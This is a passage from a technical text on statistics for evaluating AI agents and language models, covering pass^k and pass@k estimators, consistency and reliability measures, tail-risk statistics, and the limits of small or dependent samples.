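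A low pass^k is also ambiguous, because a model may be unable to do many of the tasks or may do them inconsistently. Claude Opus 4.6 has a pass^20 of 15.5%, close to Kimi-K3's 17.6%, and the numbers of tasks they passed every time are also close, at 70 and 68. But Claude Opus 4.6 failed 222 tasks every time, and its mean is only 32.1%. Its main problem is that it cannot do many of the tasks, whereas Kimi-K3 has trouble repeating its successes. These problems need different remedies, and a developer would have to look at the mean or pass@20 to know which one a model has.

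Pass^k measures ability and consistency together, which is still useful to someone who needs an agent with both, as a business usually does. It misleads only readers who attribute a difference in pass^k to consistency alone.

The same applies to graded rewards. A method that always scores 0.3 has an expected minimum of 0.3 at any k, while one that varies between 0.5 and 1 has a higher minimum but is less consistent. The gap between the mean and the minimum is a better guide to consistency than the minimum, although the gap must be small when a method's mean is close to the lowest possible score.

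### Measuring consistency apart from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the two. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, and ran each task five times. Their two benchmarks were GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant that can browse the web and handle files, and the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which leaves variation from sources such as the rounding differences described in the first section.

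Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

- Consistency covers variation between runs in the result, the actions taken and the cost.
- Robustness covers the effect of rephrased instructions, failing tools and changed data formats.
- Predictability covers how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

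For the consistency of results, each task receives the score

1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂)),

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded and s² is the sample variance of the results. They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Results can vary most when p̂ is near one half, so dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) should remove the effect of accuracy. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

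Accuracy rose steadily over the 18 months of model releases. Overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose much less. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Results varied between runs for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs can differ in more ways. Some measures did improve noticeably, including compliance with rules and the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents, gives the same overall finding.

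### Objections to these measures

Dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) does not do what it should. For results of 0 or 1, the sample variance is p̂(1 − p̂) multiplied by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, the fraction in the formula is 1.25 for every task with mixed results, whatever the success rate. Princeton University's *Methodology* limits scores to the range from 0 to 1, so such a task scores 0. A task on which all five runs agree scores 1.

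The measure is therefore the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. A task with four successes in five counts the same as one with three. Accuracy still affects the score. A method that succeeds half the time on every task would have an expected score of 0.06, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would have 0.59. Applied to the 20 attempts in Thinkingbox, the formula would give both GPT-6 Astra and Mistral-Large-3 a score of 0.746.

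This could hide progress. A model that improves from a 10% to a 50% success rate on every task falls from 0.59 to 0.06 on this measure, although it has become much more useful. But the measure makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score, so this flaw cannot explain the whole finding.

A second difficulty is comparing the trends, because accuracy and reliability are on different scales and a ten-point rise in one may not mean as much as in the other. Most of the models already scored near the top for coping with failing tools and changed data formats. Those scores had little room to rise, which limits how much the average can increase. There is good evidence that reliability improved little on these measures, but how far it lags behind accuracy depends on how the average is calculated.

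The safety score has a similar weakness. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average because an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of cases should not get a high score for the other 99%. But their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. That agent would still score 0.99, even if its catastrophes had the maximum severity of 1.

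Khanal and colleagues complain that the study by Rabanser and colleagues lacks empirical validation at scale. This seems too harsh, since the study covers 14 models and Khanal and colleagues' own covers ten, although one of the study's two benchmarks has only 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one agent program for each benchmark, and they warn that testing at temperature zero may overstate how reliable agents are in normal use.

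They answer two broader objections. The first is that better models will make separate measures of reliability unnecessary, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. They reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that two equally accurate models can fail in quite different patterns. The Thinkingbox results for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 support this reply with newer models. The second objection is that users sometimes want variety, for instance when asking for ideas. They accept this and recommend weighting the measures to suit the application.

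### Repeating a recorded success

Many benchmarks record one attempt per task, so some recorded successes are lucky. In an October 2026 audit, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues tested how many would happen again. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 (13.8% of the 87) all five times. Its mean success rate was 19.3%.

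They left out runs that failed for reasons outside the model, such as exhausted credit or a crashed test environment. Thinkingbox counts such errors as failures. This is reasonable for measuring a whole service, but it can make a model look less consistent than it is.

Most of the variation came from a minority of tasks. The median task's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.007 between runs. Among tasks whose result changed between pass, partial credit and fail, the standard deviation was 0.35.

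The proportion of unstable tasks was itself uncertain. It was 25% over the 87 tasks, but 46% when Sediqin and colleagues repeated the exercise on 50 of those tasks with the same settings. A random draw should have included about 13 unstable tasks, and they found 23. The finding that half of the passed tasks were passed every time is therefore a rough estimate for one model. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, five configurations had 180 recorded passes, and the results changed over five runs for 68 of them.

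Independent checking may be one way to raise the minimum. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, set 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method for computing how structures bend and vibrate. They made five trials per task and estimated pass@3 and pass^3:

| Set-up | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, one answer without running the code | 90.6% | 65.9% |
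| Claude Opus 5, as an agent that runs and revises its code | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Experimental set-up with separate agents for coding and testing | 97.6% | 88.8% |

The last row is only 1.1 points above the second on pass@3 but 11.7 points above it on pass^3. Reporting only the maximum would have hidden nearly all of this difference, because pass@3 was already close to its ceiling.

A separate tester makes sense given how the ordinary agents failed. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 failed runs and found that the agent had tested too few cases in 73% of them, and that the tests contained the same error as the code in 28.5%. But 17 tasks with five trials each are too few to show how large the benefit is, and the researchers describe the set-up as exploratory.

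### Does a higher minimum mean a safer method?

A higher minimum is some evidence that a method produces fewer very bad outputs. But the minimum covers only the outputs that the evaluator drew, and the method could still produce worse ones. If an agent deletes a customer's records in one conversation out of 1,000, a sample of 20 conversations will contain no deletion 98% of the time. A model that passes a task 20 times out of 20 could still have a failure rate as high as 14% on that task, at 95% confidence.

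Industries with strict safety requirements aim for far lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues mention the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A few dozen samples cannot show that a model meets a target like that. Ordinary samples are also weak evidence of how the model handles inputs designed to make it misbehave.

Scoring errors can also produce a low minimum. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct outputs, a perfect method would have a mean of 98% but a pass^20 of 67%. When Sediqin and colleagues reran the graders of Agents' Last Exam on saved outputs, between two and nine of each model's recorded passes became failures, and one or two of its recorded failures became passes.

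A simulated user can introduce errors too. In Thinkingbox, two language models reviewed 19,390 of the simulated user's replies and flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags in a sample, so the true rate is probably lower. The flagged share was 1.7% in conversations with Claude Opus 5 and 10.4% in those with GPT-5.4. If some of these replies led the agent into a mistake, they would lower pass^20 more than the mean and would affect some models more than others.

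A single difficult or faulty input can determine the minimum if an evaluator pools all the inputs, as explained in the first section. Averaging the minima over inputs reduces this effect, but on a benchmark of 20 inputs, one impossible input still lowers every method's result by 0.05. It therefore helps to check which inputs produce the lowest scores before drawing conclusions about the method.

Once bad outputs are common, the minimum also barely changes with how often they occur. If one method fails on a task 30% of the time and another 60% of the time, the chance of 16 successes in a row is 0.3% for the first and almost zero for the second. The minimum over 16 samples is therefore nearly always a failure for both methods, although the second fails twice as often. Khanal and colleagues faced this problem on tasks that take a person hours, where hardly any run succeeds completely. They gave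 partial credit for completed steps and compared the averages.

Finally, the minimum reflects only harms that the reward records. An agent that should have cancelled a booking but left it unchanged gets a 0 in Thinkingbox, and so does an agent that cancels another customer's booking. A model that refuses every request would do no damage but would still have a pass^20 of zero. To learn which method is safer, an evaluator needs a score that separates harmless failures from damaging ones.

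### Alternatives to the minimum

Three other statistics describe the bad end of the distribution without depending on k. The first is a low quantile, the reward that only a small share of outputs fall below. For example, 5% of outputs score below the 5th percentile, apart from ties. The second is the mean reward of the worst outputs, say the worst 5%, which people in finance call expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. The third is the probability that an output scores below a fixed threshold.

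These measures can rank methods differently from the minimum and from one another. In an invented example, method G scores 0.8 on 96% of its outputs and 0 on the other 4%, while method H scores 0.8 on 90% and 0.4 on the other 10%.

| Statistic | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.768 | 0.760 |
| Expected minimum of 4 | 0.679 | 0.662 |
| Expected minimum of 20 | 0.354 | 0.449 |
| 5th percentile | 0.8 | 0.4 |
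| Average of the worst 5% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Chance of scoring below 0.5 | 4% | 10% |
| Chance of scoring below 0.3 | 4% | 0% |

G has the higher expected minimum with 4 samples and H does with 20, because G fails less often than H but its failures are worse. An evaluator who reports only the minimum can therefore change which method scores higher by changing the number of samples.

A low quantile suits a target for ordinary performance, such as 95% of answers reaching a certain quality. It picks out the same output on any scale that preserves the outputs' order, so it works with reward model scores on the same input. But it doesn't measure how bad the outputs below it are. Failures make up only 4% of G's outputs, so its 5th percentile is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if every failure deleted a database.

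The average of the worst share is better when the size of a failure matters, as with financial losses. It is the only one of the three that would get worse if G's failures became more severe without becoming more frequent. However, it needs a reward scale on which differences are meaningful, and a few extreme scores can dominate it. With reward model scores, it has the same problem as the mean, usually to a greater degree, because the model was trained on few very bad outputs.

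When a clear line separates acceptable from unacceptable outputs, such as whether an answer reveals a private address, the chance of crossing it is usually the best measure. It is the easiest of the three to explain and to apply to a given amount of use. For example, an agent that leaks an address in 0.1% of conversations has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 independent conversations. However, this measure counts a slight failure the same as a disaster, and the result depends on where the evaluator puts the line. G looks safer than H with a threshold of 0.5, but less safe with a threshold of 0.3.

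For rewards of 0 or 1, these alternatives add little on a single input, because the success probability p already describes the whole distribution. Differences between inputs are more informative in this case. An evaluator can report the share of tasks on which a method succeeds at least 95% of the time, which is the Cover@τ measure described earlier with τ = 0.95. Unlike pass^20, this measure gives full credit for a task with a 96% success rate and none for a task with a 90% success rate.

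## Estimating extremes from few samples per input

Many of the evaluations described so far drew between three and twenty samples per input, which is often enough for a rough mean. But the lowest of four samples may be an ordinary output, and the highest may be well short of the method's best. The observed minimum and maximum also depend on how many samples the evaluator drew, so estimating min@k and max@k from them takes some care.

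### How far n samples reach

If rewards vary continuously, so that no two samples tie, the n samples divide the method's reward distribution into n + 1 parts. By symmetry, each part holds the same share of the probability on average, so the lowest sample is at the 1/(n + 1) quantile on average. This is the 20th percentile for four samples and the 10th for nine, and reaching the 1st takes 99 samples. The highest of four samples is at the 80th percentile on average.

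These are averages, and single sets of samples vary widely around them. In one set of four out of 16, even the lowest sample is better than the method's median output. In one set out of 20, the lowest sample is below about the 1st percentile. (The 16th percentile given earlier for the lowest of four was the median position, which is a little lower than the average.)

A small sample can miss a method's failures. If the method fails on an input with probability q, n samples contain no failures with probability (1 − q)^n.

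| Failure rate | Missed by 4 samples | Missed by 8 | Missed by 20 | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 6% | below 0.1% | 9 |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 82% | 299 |

If a method fails 10% of the time on each of a benchmark's 100 inputs, four samples per input would produce about 40 failures in 400 attempts, enough to estimate the average failure rate fairly well. But about 66 of the inputs would show no failure at all, and the evaluator might conclude that the method is reliable on those and unreliable on the other 34. The same arithmetic applies to rare successes. If one output in 20 is excellent, a set of eight samples has a 66% chance of containing no excellent output.

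Small samples give wide confidence intervals even when they contain both successes and failures. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-support agent by restarting it eight times from an intermediate point in a refund task. The agent succeeded three times, and the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 69% for its success rate from that point. The estimate of three in eight was the lowest for any intermediate point in the task. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, because an estimate is more likely to be the lowest if its sample was unlucky.

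### No failures observed

An evaluator who sees no failures in n samples can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. The 95% upper confidence limit is the rate q at which n successes in a row would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Samples, all successful | Exact limit on the failure rate | Rule of three |
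|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Four successes out of four are therefore compatible with a method that fails half the time. The rule is too pessimistic for very small n but accurate enough from about 20 samples.

The usual standard error does not reflect this. Its formula is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate, so it is zero when every sample succeeds or every sample fails. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the estimated standard errors of pass@k and pass^k are also zero in these cases, and that a zero standard error does not show that the true probability is 0 or 1. If a table reports "100% ± 0" for an input with five samples, the average is correct but the error is meaningless.

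### Noise in the observed maximum

The observed maximum is usually noisier than the mean, as noted earlier, and extra samples steady it less. For normally distributed rewards, the figures are as follows, in units of the spread:

| Samples | Standard deviation of the mean | Standard deviation of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

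If rewards on an input are normally distributed, going from 10 samples to 100 reduces the noise in the mean by two-thirds but the noise in the maximum by only about a quarter. The figures for the minimum are the same as for the maximum, because the normal distribution is symmetric. If two identical methods each produce ten samples on one input, the difference between their maxima has a standard deviation 0.83 times that of individual rewards.

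The expected minimum and maximum move further apart as the number of samples per input, n, grows, so an evaluator cannot compare raw extremes between methods with different n. Suppose the evaluator has 16 samples from one method and four from another, and both methods' rewards follow the same normal distribution. The expected maximum is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean for the first method and 1.03 for the second, and the expected minima are the same distances below it.

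The number of attempts can also vary within one evaluation. Li and colleagues planned 20 attempts per task for every model in Thinkingbox, but excluded 636 of o3-pro's attempts because of system errors. Some of o3-pro's tasks therefore have fewer than 20 valid attempts, and a perfect record is easier to achieve on 17 attempts than on 20.

A fair comparison uses the same k for both methods. With 16 samples from one method and four from the other, the evaluator can average the maximum reward over all 1,820 possible choices of four samples from the 16, then compare that average with the other method's best of four. This is better than keeping four of the 16 at random, which ignores most of the data and makes the result depend on which four are kept.

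### Averaging over every group of k

Any k of the n samples, chosen without looking at their rewards, are k independent samples, so the expected value of their highest reward is max@k. The average of this highest reward over all possible groups of k has the same expected value. It is therefore an unbiased estimator of max@k, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the evaluation. It is also less noisy than the highest reward from one group.

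There is no need to list the groups. Walder and Karkhanis sort the rewards from lowest to highest, r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ, and count how many groups have each reward as their maximum. The reward rᵢ is the highest in a group if the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 rewards below it. There are C(i − 1, k − 1) ways to choose those members, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Since there are C(n, k) groups in total, the estimator is

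max@k ≈ the sum over i of rᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k).

The lowest k − 1 rewards get no weight, because they cannot be the highest in a group of k. For min@k, the other members must come from the n − i rewards above rᵢ, so the weight becomes C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k).

Method A's four rewards from the first section, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, form six pairs:

| Reward | Pairs in which it is the higher | Pairs in which it is the lower |
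|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 |

The estimate of max@2 is (0.5 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.9)/6 = 0.767, and the estimate of min@2 is (3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.7)/6 = 0.383. Their average equals the mean reward, 0.575. This always holds when k = 2, because the higher and lower rewards in a pair add up to the pair's total.

The first section gave 0.719 and 0.431 for the same rewards and the same k. Those figures assumed that the four rewards were the method's whole distribution, so a group of two could contain the same reward twice. When the rewards are only a sample, this calculation is the plug-in estimate, which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. A repeated sample adds nothing new to a group. The plug-in estimate of max@k is therefore too low on average, and the plug-in estimate of min@k is too high. For method A, the gap widens as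 k increases:

| k | Unbiased min@k | Plug-in min@k | Unbiased max@k | Plug-in max@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.431 | 0.767 | 0.719 |
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.355 | 0.850 | 0.786 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.308 | 0.900 | 0.823 |

With thousands of samples and a large k, the numbers of groups become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Walder and Karkhanis avoid this by cancelling common factors before multiplying. Another way to get the same weights is to start with k/n for the highest reward and move down the list, multiplying the weight of rᵢ by (i − k)/(i − 1) to get the weight of rᵢ₋₁.

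Walder and Karkhanis prove that, for a fixed k, the variance of the pass@k version eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, the same rate as for the mean. An evaluator who wants a steady estimate of the best of four should therefore draw many more than four samples and keep k at 4, instead of reporting the maximum of all the samples.

### Success counts

When rewards are 0 or 1, the estimators depend only on the number of successes c among the n samples. A group of k has a maximum of 0 only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and a minimum of 1 only if all come from the c successes. This gives

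- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Chen and colleagues used the first estimator for Codex, and Yao and colleagues introduced the second with τ-bench.

Three successes in five samples give ten possible pairs. One pair contains two failures and three contain two successes, so the unbiased estimates are 90% for pass@2 and 30% for pass^2. Putting the observed rate of 0.6 into the formulas 1 − (1 − p)² and p² gives 84% and 36%. As with graded rewards, the plug-in estimates are closer together than the unbiased ones.

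### When k is close to n

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in any one evaluation, and the problem is worst when k is close to n. With ten samples and k = 8, the highest reward has 80% of the weight in the estimate of max@8, the second highest has 18%, the third has 2%, and the other seven have none.

Success counts make the problem easier to see. Suppose the true success rate is 80%, so that pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. Ten samples can give only four different estimates:

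| Successes in 10 | Estimate of pass^8 | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 11% |
| 9 | 20% | 27% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 32% |

The probability-weighted average of these estimates is exactly 16.8%, but an individual estimate is 2.2% or lower in 62% of evaluations and 100% in another 11%. The standard error is 30 percentage points.

Agarwal and colleagues use eight successes in ten trials to illustrate pass^k. They interpret the resulting 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. This confuses the estimate with the true probability. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten recorded trials, and only one contains no failure, which gives the 2.2%. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, eight users in a row would all succeed 16.8% of the time. Ten trials are too few to determine the true probability, because the 95% confidence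 interval for the success rate runs from about 44% to 97%, which corresponds to a pass^8 between 0.2% and 82%.

Their later experiment used 16 runs per condition, which is better but still gives coarse estimates. On the refund task, the estimated pass^8 ranged from 23% to 50% across simulated users with different personalities. These are the estimates for 14 and 15 successes in 16 runs, so the whole range comes from a difference of one success. This is no evidence that personality affects the agent's reliability on this task.

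Pass@k has the mirror-image problem. With ten samples and k = 8, the estimate is 0% with no successes, 80% with one, 98% with two, and 100% with three or more. A single lucky success on a hard task therefore raises the estimate by 80 percentage points.

### The bias of the plug-in estimate

The plug-in estimate of pass^k, (c/n)^k, avoids these jumps. For k = 8, eight successes in ten give 16.8%, and seven give 5.8% instead of zero. But the estimate is biased upward, which Milletarì and Kundu attribute to the upward curve of p^k. If the observed rate is equally likely to be a little above or below the true one, the overestimates raise the kth power by more than the underestimates lower it.

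The next table continues the example with a true success rate of 80% and a true pass^8 of 16.8%:

| Samples | Standard error of the unbiased estimate | Average plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points | 28.7% |
| 20 | 18 points | 22.7% |
| 40 | 11 points | 19.7% |
| 100 | 7 points | 18.0% |

The standard errors come from a formula that Milletarì and Kundu derive for the variance of the unbiased estimate:

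variance = the sum over r from 1 to k of P(r) × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)).

Here P(r) = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) is the chance that two groups of k, each chosen at random from the n samples, share r samples. Groups that share many samples tend to succeed or fail together, so averaging over them removes little noise. Two groups of eight always share at least six samples when n = 10, but usually share one or none when n = 100. Replacing p with 1 − p in the formula gives the variance of the pass@k estimate.

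For a single task with ten samples, neither estimator is much use. Both have a standard deviation of 29 points in this example, and the plug-in estimate is 12 points too high on average. The choice matters more for a benchmark average. Over 500 tasks like this one, the errors of the unbiased estimate mostly cancel, which reduces its standard error to 1.3 points. The plug-in average would still be 12 points too high, because the bias has the same direction on every task. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the plug-in estimate's standard error does not include this bias, because it measures only variation around the wrong average.

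Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate for the pass^k curves in Thinkingbox. They argue that the unbiased estimate barely separates models on difficult tasks because it is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. With 20 attempts and k = 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks a model solved on every attempt. That share was 25.2% for GPT-5.4 (128 of 507 tasks) and 8.7% for GPT-5.2 (44 tasks). The plug-in estimate also counts each task with 19 successes as 0.36 and each task with 18 as 0.12, which is why the previous section's table has 30.6% for GPT-5.4.

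This credit is too high on average. A task with a true success rate of 95% has a pass^20 of 36%, but its plug-in estimate averages 52%. At a 90% success rate, the true value is 12% and the estimate averages 26%. In the previous section's figures, the credit adds 5.4 points for GPT-5.4 but only 1.3 for GPT-6 Astra, which has fewer near-perfect records. This makes the gap between the two models look smaller.

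Li and colleagues are right that a statistic that is zero for most weak models is not very informative. Using a smaller k solves this without adding bias. With 20 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is above zero for any task with at least five successes, and it depends much less on whether a single attempt failed.

### Beyond the number of samples drawn

Evaluators sometimes want max@k or pass@k for a k larger than n, for example to predict from 16 attempts per problem how many problems a model would solve with 1,000 attempts at each. No unbiased estimator exists in this case. For pass@k, this is because the expected value of any estimate based on n attempts is a polynomial in the success rate p of degree at most n. But pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which has degree k, so the two cannot be equal for every p when k is greater than n.

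Adding more tasks does not make up for having too few attempts at each one. Suppose an evaluator runs one attempt per task and half the attempts succeed. Every task might have a 50% success rate, or half the tasks might always succeed and the other half always fail. Pass@2 is 75% in the first case and 50% in the second. One attempt per task cannot distinguish these cases, even with a million tasks, but a second attempt at each task would.

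Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general version of this. They treat the tasks as random draws from a large population and pool the success counts. If p is a task's success rate, the counts from n attempts per task determine the averages over tasks of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, and nothing more about how success rates differ between tasks. These averages determine pass@k for every k up to n. For larger k, the counts are usually consistent with a range of pass@k values, however many tasks the evaluator has. The exceptions are special patterns of counts, such as every attempt at every task succeeding.

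In one example, two populations of tasks give exactly the same distribution of success counts over 64 attempts. In the first population, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance of failing k attempts in a row is 1/(k + 1). In the second, success rates take only a finite number of values, all above zero, so the chance of failing k attempts in a row eventually falls exponentially with k. Results from 64 attempts per task cannot show which population the tasks come from.

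The uncertainty comes mainly from tasks that can easily go unsolved in n attempts but be solved in k. A task with a 0.2% success rate has a 97% chance of no successes in 16 attempts, which is the same result an impossible task would give. Yet it has an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. For n = 16 and k = 1,000, the tasks that cause this uncertainty have success rates between roughly 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 16.

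To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh used the public data from *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem. They examined Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, GSM8K and CodeContests. They treated each problem's success rate over the 10,000 samples as its true rate. They then worked out what one could learn about the failure rate at k = 1,000 from unlimited tasks of the same kind with only 16 attempts at each.

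With 16 attempts per task, the highest possible failure rate on MATH was 183 times the lowest for the 8B model and 2,612 times the lowest for the 70B model. The smallest factor across the four combinations of model and benchmark was 1.5. With 64 attempts per task, the possible values differed by only about 3% for MATH and were almost identical for GSM8K. Sixteen attempts were far too few to predict the failure rate on MATH at 1,000 attempts, while 64 were nearly enough in principle. A real benchmark has a limited number of tasks, which adds sampling error to these ranges.

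The large factors apply to failure rates, and the same uncertainty can look smaller when expressed as a success rate. If the failure rate at k = 1,000 could be anything from 0.02% to 4%, it would be uncertain by a factor of 200, but pass@1,000 would be between 96% and 99.98%. That range may be precise enough for estimating how many problems a model can solve, but not for estimating how often a safeguard holds against 1,000 attempts.

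Singh and Singh also give a simple range for the failure rate that needs only the share of tasks with no successes. If this share is 20% after 16 attempts, the failure rate after 32 attempts is between 4% (0.2²) and 20%. The lower limit applies if all tasks have the same success rate, and the upper limit if the unsolved tasks are impossible. After 1,000 attempts, the range runs from practically zero to 20%, so it is of little help. With a limited number of tasks, the evaluator should start from a confidence interval for the 20% share.

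Even 10,000 failed samples don't prove that a problem is impossible. In the CodeContests data, 87 of the 140 problems had no successes. Treating them as impossible gives a failure rate of 71.3% at k = 1,000. A standard correction that gives every problem a small positive success rate lowers this to 67.8%. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a problem with no successes in 10,000 attempts could still have a 26% chance of being solved within 1,000.

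### Forecasts from a statistical model

Forecasting pass@k for large k therefore requires an assumption about the success rates that the samples do not reveal. A common choice is the beta-binomial model, which assumes that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes, depending on its two parameters. The evaluator fits these parameters to the observed counts and uses the fitted distribution to predict pass@k for any k.

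According to Singh and Singh, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prefer this model to the usual method of fitting a curve to pass@k and extending it, and they assign extra samples to the hardest problems. An estimate is useful because measuring pass@10,000 directly takes at least 10,000 samples per problem, more than most evaluators can collect. Easy problems reach 100% at small k and add nothing to the uncertainty at large k, so it makes sense to use the extra samples on hard ones.

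Singh and Singh, who do not reject such forecasts, tested the beta-binomial model on the same four data sets, using the version of the data in which no success rate is exactly zero. On three of the data sets, the forecast failure rate at k = 1,000 was 4.5% to 29% higher, in relative terms, than the upper end of the 95% interval from the 10,000 samples. Those forecasts were too pessimistic but usable for many purposes. On the fourth, GSM8K, the forecast failure rate was too low by a factor of at least 85.

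The forecast is wrong because of a single problem, which the 70B model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. Its success rate on each of the other 126 problems was above 20%. A smooth curve fitted to those 126 assigns almost no probability to a problem hundreds of times harder, yet this problem accounts for nearly all the failures at k = 1,000. The error is small in absolute terms, since the true failure rate averaged over the benchmark is about 0.2%, but the forecast would badly mislead someone who cared about the last few failures.

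Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate over inputs instead of over samples on one input. They estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful behaviour and find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. This lets them forecast the risk for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they tested. A developer who tests thousands of queries before release and then serves millions has little choice but to extrapolate in a similar way.

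Both approaches allow forecasts to be checked against larger samples. A match is good evidence that the assumed pattern holds over the range checked, but weaker evidence that it holds further out, where an isolated case like the hard GSM8K problem may dominate. A forecast is easier to judge if the evaluator reports it separately from the values measured at k up to n and names the assumed model.

Spending more samples on hard problems also changes how the evaluator has to analyse the results, because the estimators above assume that the evaluator fixed n before seeing any results. Suppose an evaluator samples each problem until the first success and then divides successes by attempts. For a problem with a true success rate of 10%, this estimate would average 26%, because the sampling always stops just after a success.

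### Samples that are not independent

All the formulas in this section assume independent samples. The worst violation is accidental copying. If an evaluation program sends the same seed with every request, or a cache returns the stored answer to a repeated prompt, 20 samples may be 20 copies of one. A method that fails 30% of the time would then show 20 successes out of 20 in 70% of tests, compared with less than 0.1% if the samples were independent. After seeing 20 successes, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the failure rate is below 14%.

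Partial dependence has a milder effect of the same kind. For the mean, n samples with a correlation of ρ between any two of them are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent samples. Twenty samples with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about seven, and with a correlation of 0.2 about four. However large n becomes, the value never exceeds 1/ρ. The formula does not carry over exactly to the minimum and maximum, but dependence reduces their reach too. If 20 samples consist of five different outputs with four copies of each, a 10% failure rate goes unnoticed 59% of the time instead of 12%.

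Agents can also affect one another's results through their environment. If one attempt issues a refund and the next starts from the same database, the second agent finds the refund already made. Li and colleagues therefore reset the database before every attempt in Thinkingbox and give each attempt its own session, with no shared records or stored tool results. They note that pass@k would be unreliable otherwise.

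Shared conditions, such as the outage mentioned earlier, are harder to remove. If an evaluator runs all 20 attempts in the same hour, pass^k can differ from its value for attempts spread over a month. Spreading the runs over several days brings the estimate closer to performance in ordinary use. An evaluator comparing two methods can alternate between them so that a bad hour doesn't affect only one.

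A low temperature makes outputs more alike without making the draws dependent. If 20 samples at temperature 0.2 are nearly identical, the method may vary little at that setting, in which case the narrow gap between its minimum and maximum reward is a correct finding. That finding does not apply to the same model at temperature 1.0, which is a different generation method. At temperature 0, the server's load causes most of the variation, so requests sent at the same moment may vary less than requests sent on different days.

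Counting the distinct outputs for each input is an easy way to check for copying. Identical one-word answers are not a concern, but two long answers that match word for word at temperature 1.0 almost certainly came from a repeated seed or a cache.

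## Comparing methods across many inputs

A benchmark score is an average over many inputs, and evaluators usually want to know whether one method's average is really higher than another's. The score is uncertain because each input's result depends on which outputs the method happened to produce, and because the benchmark contains only some of the inputs its authors could have chosen. Drawing more samples per input reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the outputs.

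### Variation within and between inputs

Suppose a benchmark has M inputs with n samples each, and the inputs are independent random draws from a large population of similar ones. The variance of the benchmark mean is then

between-input variance / M + average within-input variance / (M × n).

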